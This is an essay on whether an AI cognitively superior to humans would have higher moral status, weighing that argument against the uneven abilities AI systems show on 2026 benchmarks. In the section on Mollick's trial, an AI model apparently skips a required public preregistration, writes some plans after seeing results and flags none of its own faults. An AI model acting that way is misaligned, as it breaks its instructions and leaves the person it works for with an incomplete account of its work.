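# Uneven AI abilities and the idea of an AI that is cognitively superior to humans

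## What is the argument that a superior AI would outrank people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outdo people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. This mixed record bears on the old ethical question of what makes one being count for more than another. Many philosophers answer that mental abilities do, and some have noticed the awkward consequence that a machine with greater mental abilities than any human would seem to count for more than any human. Whether that follows depends partly on what "greater abilities" means for a system that is far ahead of people at one task and behind them at the next. One can ask this without deciding whether any AI system, present or future, matters morally at all.

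A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else. A car has no moral status, though smashing one may wrong its owner. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (Clarke and Savulescu, 2021), if a being has moral status, harming it is bad in at least one respect, and anyone who wants to justify the harm has to take that into account.

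Moral status also seems to come in levels. Nearly everyone thinks killing a person is worse than killing a frog. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel adds dogs, bacteria and trees to the comparison, and notes that most philosophers put humans at the top. They say humans have full moral status, which is the status that people usually give to ordinary adult humans and often assume to be the highest there is. Schwitzgebel compares it to a fuel gauge, which cannot go above "full".

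One answer to why it is worse to kill the person is that the person is human. Bernard Williams defended a similar view, arguing that "it's a human being" is a reason to favour someone in a way that "he's white" is not. Clarke and Savulescu reply that "it's a human being" sounds compelling to humans because they are human, and that "he's white" may sound just as compelling to a white supremacist. They also discuss Jeff McMahan's case of a chimpanzee that acquires the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child, for example through gene editing. A rule that reserves full moral status for members of cognitively sophisticated species ranks this "superchimp" below the child, which seems wrong. Such a rule also denies full moral status to every AI, whatever goes on inside it, because a machine has no species.

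So most philosophers turn to a capacity-based account, on which a being's moral status depends on its own abilities and not on its species. The person counts for more than the frog because the person has some mental ability that the frog lacks, or has far more of it. Philosophers disagree about which ability this is, and Clarke and Savulescu list several proposals: the ability to will (Warren Quinn), planning for the future (Peter Singer), self-awareness (McMahan) and the capacity to care (Agnieszka Jaworska). The disagreement hardly matters in the frog case, because an ordinary adult is ahead of the frog on every one of these. None of the proposals includes anything frogs do better than people, such as catching flies with their tongues.

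### The species-overlap argument

Capacity-based accounts face a problem even without AI, because newborn babies and some adults with severe cognitive impairments cannot plan for the future. Dombrowski (2022), in *Porphyry, the Argument from Species Overlap, and Rationality*, finds the first known argument from this fact in *De abstinentia*, a defence of vegetarianism by the ancient philosopher Porphyry (c. 234–305). Porphyry thought it absurd to extend justice to humans who live by sensation alone, without reason, but deny it to the ox that ploughs. Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) brought the argument into the modern debate about animals. Singer observed that all humans can feel pain but so can other animals, and that only humans can solve complex mathematical problems but not all humans can.

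Philosophers call this the species-overlap argument. The older name, "the argument from marginal cases", is still common, though Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, objects to it because the humans in question are exactly as human as everyone else. He also sets out the standard that a dividing criterion would have to meet: it must be morally relevant, and all humans and only humans must satisfy it. Applied to abilities, the argument runs:

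1. An ability justifies ranking every human above every other animal only if it is morally relevant, every human has it and no other animal has it.
2. No ability meets that standard.
3. So no ability justifies ranking every human above every other animal.

The claim that no ability meets the standard needs very little evidence. A baby is enough to rule out language. Dombrowski stresses that the argument does not require animals to be rational. A person in a persistent vegetative state has no rationality, and many animals surpass that person in cognitive capacity, whether or not we call that capacity "reason".

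A defender of the human ranking might answer that a baby has full moral status because it belongs to a species whose ordinary adults have the ability. Clarke and Savulescu find this arbitrary, since it bases the baby's status on what others can do but denies full status to an animal whose own abilities are as sophisticated as the baby's. The defender could instead appeal to the baby's potential, but an unfertilised egg and a sperm together also have the potential to become an adult.

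Horta (2014), in *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap*, concedes that the argument from species overlap cannot prove by itself that people should consider animals' interests. He thinks it does show that no testable criterion will favour all humans over all other animals, including criteria based on relationships, such as bonds of sympathy, because some humans have no such bonds. Faunalytics' *Species Overlap*, a summary of Horta's article, describes the remaining choice as either keeping the criterion and accepting that people may treat the humans who fail it as they now treat animals, or dropping the criterion.

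Most people will find it easier to drop cognitive capacity as the criterion. Singer's article *Speciesism and moral status* (2009) names superior cognitive capacity as the most obvious reason for ranking humans above animals. Instead of dropping the criterion, it recommends replacing the belief in the equal value of human life with a graduated view that covers both animals and humans. There is no obvious reason for such a view to stop at the human level.

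### The reversed argument

Clarke and Savulescu press the point. If humans rank above animals because of their superior cognitive capacities, they reason, then people should be open to the possibility that beings with capacities superior to those of humans would rank above humans. Applied to AI, and set out like the earlier argument, this gives:

1. Greater cognitive ability gives higher moral status.
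2. Some AI system is, or will be, cognitively superior to humans.
3. So that AI system has, or will have, higher moral status than humans.

This is the reversed argument. A reader can accept its conclusion, or find it so hard to believe that it counts against the idea that greater ability gives higher status. Either way, the argument is relevant mainly to people who explain the frog case by ability. Someone who thinks the examples of the baby and the ox already refute that explanation has no reason to accept the argument's opening premise.

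Clarke and Savulescu imagine a runaway trolley that will kill one human unless somebody diverts it onto a side-track, where it will kill five sheep. Most people would divert it. By the same reasoning, beings as far above humans as humans are above sheep might think themselves entitled to sacrifice many humans to save one of their own, or to experiment on humans. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, asks whether people ought to admit that such an AI should come first in an emergency, just as a rescuer would save a baby rather than a dog from a house fire. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review of research on machine consciousness, connects the worry to Shelly Kagan's hierarchical theory of moral status and warns that AI systems with superhuman status could acquire a legitimate claim on scarce resources, even at humanity's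 expense.

Nicholas Agar concludes that people have good reason not to create beings of higher status than themselves. Ingmar Persson accuses him of bias. Persson argues that if such beings sacrificed humans only where morality allowed it, there could be no moral objection.

Uncertainty about moral status might be enough to decide whom to rescue. Suppose a human and a post-human (a person with radically enhanced abilities) are both about to die, and a rescuer can save only one. Clarke and Savulescu argue that the rescuer should save the post-human, other things being equal. If the two have equal status, saving either is permissible, but if the post-human has higher status, saving the human is wrong, so only saving the post-human is sure to be permissible. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the post-human has lower status. The omission seems fair for an enhanced human, who presumably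 keeps whatever gave humans their status and adds to it. It seems much less fair for an AI, which could reason better than any person and still lack whatever gives humans their status.

Definitions in this literature often settle in advance whether an AI is superior to humans. Schwitzgebel defines superhuman AI as similar to humans in all morally relevant respects, except that it vastly exceeds them in at least one. Such a system is superior in the respects that matter, without any need to weigh strengths against weaknesses. He treats "divergent" AI separately, as a source of further conceptual difficulty. Actual AI systems have uneven abilities, far above the human level in some tasks and below it in others, so they don't obviously fit his definition of superhuman AI.

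### What each argument needs

The species-overlap argument requires only that no ability separates all humans from all other animals. One human who lacks an ability, or one animal that has it, is enough to rule it out as the dividing line. No one has to weigh language against memory, or decide whether a particular ape is cleverer overall than a particular child. If abilities are spread unevenly across species, the argument is stronger.

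The reversed argument depends on showing that some AI is superior to humans, which is difficult when AI abilities are uneven. An AI that beats every living person at one task is superior at that task, but that alone does not show that it is cognitively superior without qualification.

There is also a logical difference. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, start from the principle that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them grounds it. The species-overlap argument relies on a similar principle. Schwitzgebel and Garza use theirs to argue that some possible AIs would deserve consideration similar to that of humans because they would differ from humans in no relevant respect. The principle rules out a difference in status without a relevant difference, but it does not imply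 that every relevant difference, however large, brings a difference in status. The reversed argument needs something close to that second claim.

Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* includes a companion argument about differences between people. If greater intellectual capacity justified better treatment, the interests of Newton or Einstein would outweigh those of nearly everyone else, and the cleverer person would win any conflict between two people. Hardly anyone accepts this. Moral status may level off once a being has enough of the relevant ability (the threshold view), or it may keep rising with ability (the degree view), in which case people are wrong to reject the conclusion about Einstein. The argument that a superior AI would outrank people assumes that moral status keeps rising, at least up to the AI's level of ability.

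Apart from that, the argument rests on two assumptions, one behind each premise. Calling some AI cognitively superior to humans assumes that AI systems and people can be ranked overall. This was harmless in the frog comparison because every ability on the philosophers' lists favored the same side. But an AI with uneven abilities is better than people at some things and worse at others, so someone has to explain how to combine the wins and losses into an overall ranking, or show that there is no need to.

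The claim that greater cognitive ability gives higher moral status assumes that the abilities being ranked are the ones that matter morally. A pocket calculator is better than any human at long division, but it would be strange to infer anything about its moral status from that. When Schwitzgebel and Garza describe AI that would deserve rights like those of people, they require a human-like capacity for joy and suffering as well as human-like reasoning. *Artificial Persons* (2026), an essay on the moral status of AI systems, bases that status on two powers taken from John Rawls: the capacity to understand and act on moral principles that people can justify to one another, and the capacity to form and pursue a vision of one's own good. Neither is the same as a high score on a mathematics test, though an AI might have both.

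Some people reject the reversed argument because they hold that intelligence without feeling gives no moral status. This objection does not depend on uneven abilities, since it would apply equally to an AI that surpassed people at every intellectual task. *Artificial Persons* contains the reply that the difference between no feeling and the faintest feeling is too small to justify such a large change in moral status.

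The argument depends on whether AI systems and people can be ranked overall, and whether the ranked abilities are the ones that bear on moral status. It also requires "cognitive ability" to mean the same thing in both premises. Suppose researchers established that an AI ranks above all humans on a scale built mostly from mathematics and programming, and suppose McMahan were right that full moral status requires self-awareness. We still could not conclude that either the AI or humans outrank the other.

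## At what do AI systems now beat people, and at what do they still fail?

AI systems now trail people at far fewer tasks than they did two years ago, but their abilities are still uneven.

AI abilities were uneven before today's chatbots. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the eyesight and mobility of a one-year-old.

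*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, 2023) gave this pattern its usual name. The paper uses "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks that AI can handle and tasks that look about as hard but are beyond it. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work unaided, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. On 18 realistic tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants with the model finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. On a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it, presumably because many of them trusted a wrong answer.

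The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later wrote of "jagged intelligence", a term that O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced to his post of 25 July 2024. Karpathy wrote in the post that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems and still get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later, Mollick pointed him to the consultant paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have seen it.

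Here are some results from 2026, with human baselines where possible. A human baseline is the measured score of a stated group of people on a test. A dash means the published result didn't include one.

| Task | AI system and date | AI score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | leading models, 2026 | level with experts or above | 65% (experts, 2023) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | GPT-6 Astra, September | 98% | — |
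| Korean university entrance exam, mathematics and English reading | Claude Opus 5.5, November | 74 of 74 | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | people can solve every game |
| ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's own context management | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 100.0% | people can solve every game |
| Reading analogue clocks | a leading model, April | about 50% | about 89% (2025 test) |
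| Long tasks on a computer desktop | GPT-6 Astra, September | 72.6% | — |
| Professional work with visual documents, harder criteria | Claude Fable 5.2, November | 57% | — |
| Loading a washing machine with a simulated robot | nine models, November | no items loaded | — |

### Where AI systems are ahead

The science questions come from GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry problems whose writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. When David Rein and colleagues published the set in 2023, people who had or were working on a PhD in the relevant subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access, and GPT-4 got 39%. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) reports that models now match or beat the specialists on questions of this kind. The specialists were answering questions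 in their own subject, while a single model answers questions in all three.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the hardest, in Tier 4, are at research level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 at about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98%, which is the company's own figure. The closest thing to a human baseline is a 2025 contest held by Epoch, in which about forty strong mathematics students and specialists worked in teams on 23 easier FrontierMath problems. The average team solved about 19%.

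The last clean comparison between AI and people in competition mathematics is more than a year old. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That was enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won, but a few students got full marks. School examinations are now easy for the best models, though not for every model. For The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), a reporter gave the Korean university entrance papers to three systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got everything right and, by its own estimate, took less than five minutes. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of 46 in mathematics, and the free version of Perplexity left two questions blank because it could not read a chart and a graph. The reporter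 did not control for settings or tools, so the trial is a poor basis for ranking the three.

The most impressive result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been unproved since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library declared the proof correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

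Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Alpöge is a professional mathematician who chose the problem and worked on it for months, so the result doesn't show what Claude would have done alone, though no mathematician had solved the problem without Claude.

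### Where people are ahead, or were until recently

Until this summer, ARC-AGI-3 was probably the clearest example of people outperforming AI. It is a set of small turn-based games from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions they need. The best model scored below 1% in March 2026.

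By September the result depended on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The score was 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, were 70.3% and 100.0%.

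It isn't obvious which setup is fairer. ARC Prize prefers the standard one because it treats every company's model alike, and it believes an AI with general abilities should succeed in it. But human players remember their reasoning between moves without having to write it down, and the setup that preserves a model's reasoning seems closer to that. In this setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

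ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, but its statement that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" does not mean that each person solved them all. For the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that between two and ten people tried each task, and that at least two people solved each task included in the test. A typical person could therefore fail many of the tasks and the human figure would still be 100%. On the oldest version, ARC-AGI-1, two testers individually scored 97% and 98%, and ARC Prize's *Results* now lists several models at 98.5%.

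Clock reading is a simpler failure. The 50% figure in Exame comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, published in April 2026. Reading a dial requires finding the hands, telling the hour hand from the minute hand, estimating both angles and combining them into a time. A study by researchers in China and Spain found that models did worst when the dial or the hands looked unusual. Part of the problem may be that online photographs of clocks mostly show a few times, such as ten past ten. People scored about 89% on ClockBench, a 2025 test that includes many odd dials. The April figure predates GPT-6 Astra and its successors, which may well do better, though vision is still the weak spot of current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave simple questions to 18 models, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

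OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. It still fails at more than a quarter of the work, but it is hard to say whether people would do better. On the original OSWorld in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%.

Google's new test of office work shows the same gap. *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) launched the test on 10 November with 200 tasks. Spider's Web's Polish article *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* ("They write poems but can't cope with a building plan") describes one of them. The system gets the floor plans, cross-sections and elevations of a five-storey building, and must find doors and windows that don't match between drawings and present the errors in a slide deck with clippings as evidence. Google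 estimates that an experienced specialist would need three to eight hours per task.

Experts wrote about 70 weighted criteria for grading each task, some easy and some hard. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 did best, meeting 57% of the hard criteria by weight. The next two models scored 54% and 53%, but these differences are too small to be statistically reliable. Rijo's *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (2026) gives Fable 73.3%, which presumably includes the easy criteria.

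This doesn't mean that Fable finished 57% of the projects, since it could have missed something in every one. It also doesn't show that Fable is worse than a specialist, because Artificial Analysis lists no score for people, and an architect with one afternoon for five floors would probably miss some of the criteria too. On a different test, which involves answering questions from a large collection of documents, Snowflake's *Accuracy at What Cost?* found that the best AI systems match human accuracy but take five times as much effort to do so. Snowflake sells data software, so it has an interest in the subject.

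The best evidence for Moravec's observation today comes from robots. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a 25 November test in which nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra did very well at playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models loaded five dishes in total.

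Part of the problem was the equipment. The main difficulty was grasping, and a person might also struggle to do laundry by writing code to move three-fingered hands. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, engineers changed only the control software, not the model, and the success rate at standing three bottles upright rose from five in ten to ten in ten.

### Unevenness within a single subject

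A list of subjects that AI systems are good and bad at would leave out a lot, because the same system can do well on some tasks within a subject and badly on others.

Software work is the best-measured example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In late 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of the time at tasks of 27 minutes. People also fail more often at longer tasks, but a programmer who can be trusted with only half an hour's work would not usually have an even chance of completing a job ten times as long. Newer models can complete longer tasks.

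Developers now also publish some figures on consistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a set of spreadsheet-analysis questions correctly on all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, tests how reliably AI models answer easy questions. It contains 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and weaker models' scores fell much further.

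Some of that is arithmetic. A system that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes fall at random, will get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. People would make mistakes too if they had to count mugs over and over. But the mistakes matter for comparing abilities, because a single try can make a system seem to have completely mastered a task when it hasn't.

Open-ended work shows a different kind of unevenness. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and writes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he asked it to find an unsolved empirical problem in his own field, get the data and write the paper. Fable estimated that new company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable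 change, which suggests that many of the extra companies never did much.

Mollick's first impression is that Fable's paper is better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it is 182 pages long because Fable answered each criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. Fable was supposed to register its methods publicly in advance, but it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some after seeing earlier results.

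Mollick also asked Fable for a website that recreated a notoriously hard literature course W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The scholarship was sound when he checked it, but the first version was dull and the second was a children's game. Fable fixed each fault within minutes of his complaint but flagged none on its own.

Mollick calls the result "Jagged AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This is one user's trial, nobody has fully checked the economics paper, and Mollick isn't sure how much of the trouble came from Fable's poor taste and how much from his own vague instructions. But users of GPT-6.2 Astra have similar complaints. Mowshowitz, summarising their reactions, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

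### Failures that did not last

AI systems no longer make many of their best-known mistakes of the last few years. The leading models now correctly identify 9.9 as bigger than 9.11. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025), and GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8%. Models tested by University of Edinburgh researchers read clock hands correctly less than a quarter of the time, so even the 50% in Stanford's report was probably progress.

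When a model stops making a famous mistake, it may only have learned the right answer, which is by then all over the internet. ARC Prize guards against this by keeping its test tasks private. Kelly and colleagues took elementary errors that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. The best models got nearly all of them right on a single try, so the improvement seems to go beyond the famous cases.

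This is awkward for anyone who rejects the reversed argument by pointing to something AI still can't do. In March 2026 they could have pointed to ARC-AGI-3, but by September that would have been a weak example. This doesn't mean that every remaining failure will disappear.

### What one failure predicts

People who can prove theorems can nearly always add up a shopping bill. Because human skills go together like this, when a person fails at something easy, there is good reason to expect them to fail at harder, related things. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this kind of inference is often wrong for AI.

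One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. A solver who takes the remark as an instruction subtracts five and gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals. A teacher would doubt that a child who made this mistake had understood the original problem.

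Mitchell thinks tests designed for people are unreliable measures of AI for the same reason. A bar exam is some evidence of a human candidate's legal ability partly because the candidate has not memorised thousands of books. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, probably because its training data included the earlier problems. She also cites a network that learned to spot malignant skin lesions partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant ones.

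Her examples come mostly from older systems, and memorisation can't explain a new proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. But the basic point still holds for current models. GPT-6.2 Astra can score 100% on unfamiliar puzzle games but fail to put a sock in a washing machine. People have isolated weaknesses too (someone who can't recognise faces may be an excellent lawyer), but these are uncommon enough to have medical names.

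Google's researchers took away Gemini 4 Carbon's tool for looking at images and had the model do the office tasks without it. Spider's Web reports that it turned pictures into text characters and wrote scripts to analyse them, and that its score on the hard criteria fell by only about six percentage points. An architect who couldn't see the drawings would score close to zero. So an AI that sees poorly may still succeed at work for which people need their eyes, and its success at such work doesn't show that it sees well.

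The failures that people hear about are also a biased sample. Someone who asks a chatbot ten easy questions and gets one wrong answer will post the wrong one. *Humanity's First Exam* deliberately selected its questions in a similar way. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure had "Shock Value", meaning that it looked absurd next to what the model could otherwise do. This is a sensible way to find faults that need fixing, but it can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it excludes the easy questions that all five models answered correctly every time.

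The choice of tasks affects how AI and people compare. A test made up entirely of optical illusions would make human vision look broken, and a test of multiplying six-digit numbers in one's head would make people look even worse. Companies also choose which results to announce, which can favour AI. A fair measure of the gap would need a representative sample of intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed list to draw it from.

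## Can one score rank AI systems and people together?

There is no agreed list of intellectual tasks, but researchers can still combine existing tests. The best-known attempt for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. If researchers could calculate the same score for people, they could check directly whether some AI system is cognitively superior to humans, as the reversed argument assumes.

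### How the Epoch index works

A simple average of test results would be unfair because different models take different tests. Companies seldom run new models on tests that have become too easy, and many older models never took the harder tests that came later. Epoch uses a method from education, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, adapted this method to AI. If several models have taken the same two tests, their scores show which test is harder. The index includes 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

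Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A test's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. For example, the puzzle test ARC-AGI and a machine-learning test called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

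A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once, with a range of uncertainty for each. A model needs at least four scores that aren't close to 0% or 100%. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Scores on Epoch AI's index mean nothing by themselves, and a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and cautions that a highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field.

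Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a test counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult tests. This is circular, but so is rating chess players by their results against each other, and that works well. However, "difficult" therefore always means difficult for AI models.

### The general factor among AI models

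One number is a good summary only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI checked this by ranking the models on each test and comparing the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 over all pairs of tests, 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. So a model's rank in one category is a good guide to its rank in another.

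Some of this agreement arises only because models have improved over time. A 2019 model is worse than a 2025 model at nearly everything, so any two tests that include both will tend to rank them in the same order.

Epoch also used principal component analysis, a way to find the main patterns in a large table of scores. The method treats each model as a point in space, with one coordinate for each test. The points form a cloud, and the first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is a weighted sum of its test scores, with the weights chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible between models. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. If the tests were unrelated, the cloud would be roughly round and no direction would stand out.

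Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component accounts for about half of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on this component tends to score high on every test. Psychologists use the term "general factor" for a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

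The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. Success at long computer tasks raises a model's score on it, while success at vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems lowers the score. The post calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The data predate the Riemann Hypothesis proof, and the weakness at mathematics was presumably a feature of those earlier Claude models.

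Epoch's post offers two explanations for the general factor. A single underlying ability may make a model better at everything, or companies may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Both would produce much the same scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

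In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared this pattern with the one in people. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 tests. Eight tests had enough overlap to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive. For the 19 models with complete scores on five core tests, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, or 77% after he removed the general improvement over time.

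Krakauer argues that the general factor weakened as companies began to specialise. On the five core tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Each period has only seven models, so the drop could be due to chance. He found no statistically reliable second dimension.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, which he interprets as models gaining some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself would produce roughly this result. The five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's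 average was −0.24.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used far more data. They analyzed individual answers from over 4,000 openly available models on six tests, though many of these models are modified copies of one another. They compared several structures and preferred one with a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each test. They concluded that neither a single ability nor six unrelated ones could explain the answers.

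Their ranking of models by the general factor was similar overall to the public leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by the general factor. So even among AI models alone, a single score is much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at identifying the best.

### Why the general factor does not extend to people

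None of these analyses included any people. A principal component describes how the test-takers in the data differ from each other, so these components describe only how models differ from other models. Suppose that fit dogs both run and swim faster than unfit dogs. A researcher who studied only dogs would find a general factor of fitness, but she couldn't use it to tell whether a duck is more athletic than a dog. Finding a second general factor in a separate study of ducks wouldn't help either. In the same way, finding one general factor in people and another in AI models doesn't show that a single score can rank them together.

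We can also test directly whether one ability explains the scores of both AI systems and people. Suppose a single ability determined every expected score, and more of it meant a higher expected score on every test. If Ann had more of this ability than Bob, she would beat him on every test, apart from luck. The tests could differ in difficulty and in how steeply scores rise with ability, but this would only change the size of the gap between Ann and Bob, never reverse it. So if Ann is clearly better on one test and Bob is clearly better on another, no such single ability explains their scores.

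People and AI models have often each been ahead on different tests. In December 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the average human test-taker scored 60%. But on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of the GPQA science questions, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, and leading models were already far ahead of them. The Epoch formula cannot reproduce both results with one number for people and one for the model, because it would have to put people above the model to explain the puzzles and below it to explain the science questions.

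GPT-6.2 has since overtaken the average person on ARC-AGI-2, so this example no longer works for the newest models. Making a similar argument about them would require a test on which people still clearly do better.

### Adding people to the index

For the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, researchers tried to put people on the scale anyway. They collected published human scores on the tests in the index and entered each group of people as if it were another model. When they used all 38 tests, the average human ranked above the experts.

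This happened because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have historically been hard for AI models. The index measures difficulty by how well AI models do, so it credited these people with solving very difficult problems. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests.

The researchers then removed eight tests that were easy for people but hard for AI. That gave the expected order, with average humans at the bottom, then "skilled generalists" such as PhD students working outside their own subject, then experts, then committees of experts and exceptional individuals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the experts, and GPT-5 was between the experts and the committees.

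The lab stated that this scale covers only technical and scientific tests. It would be a poor basis for calling any model superior to people overall, because getting a sensible order required dropping tests on which people did well.

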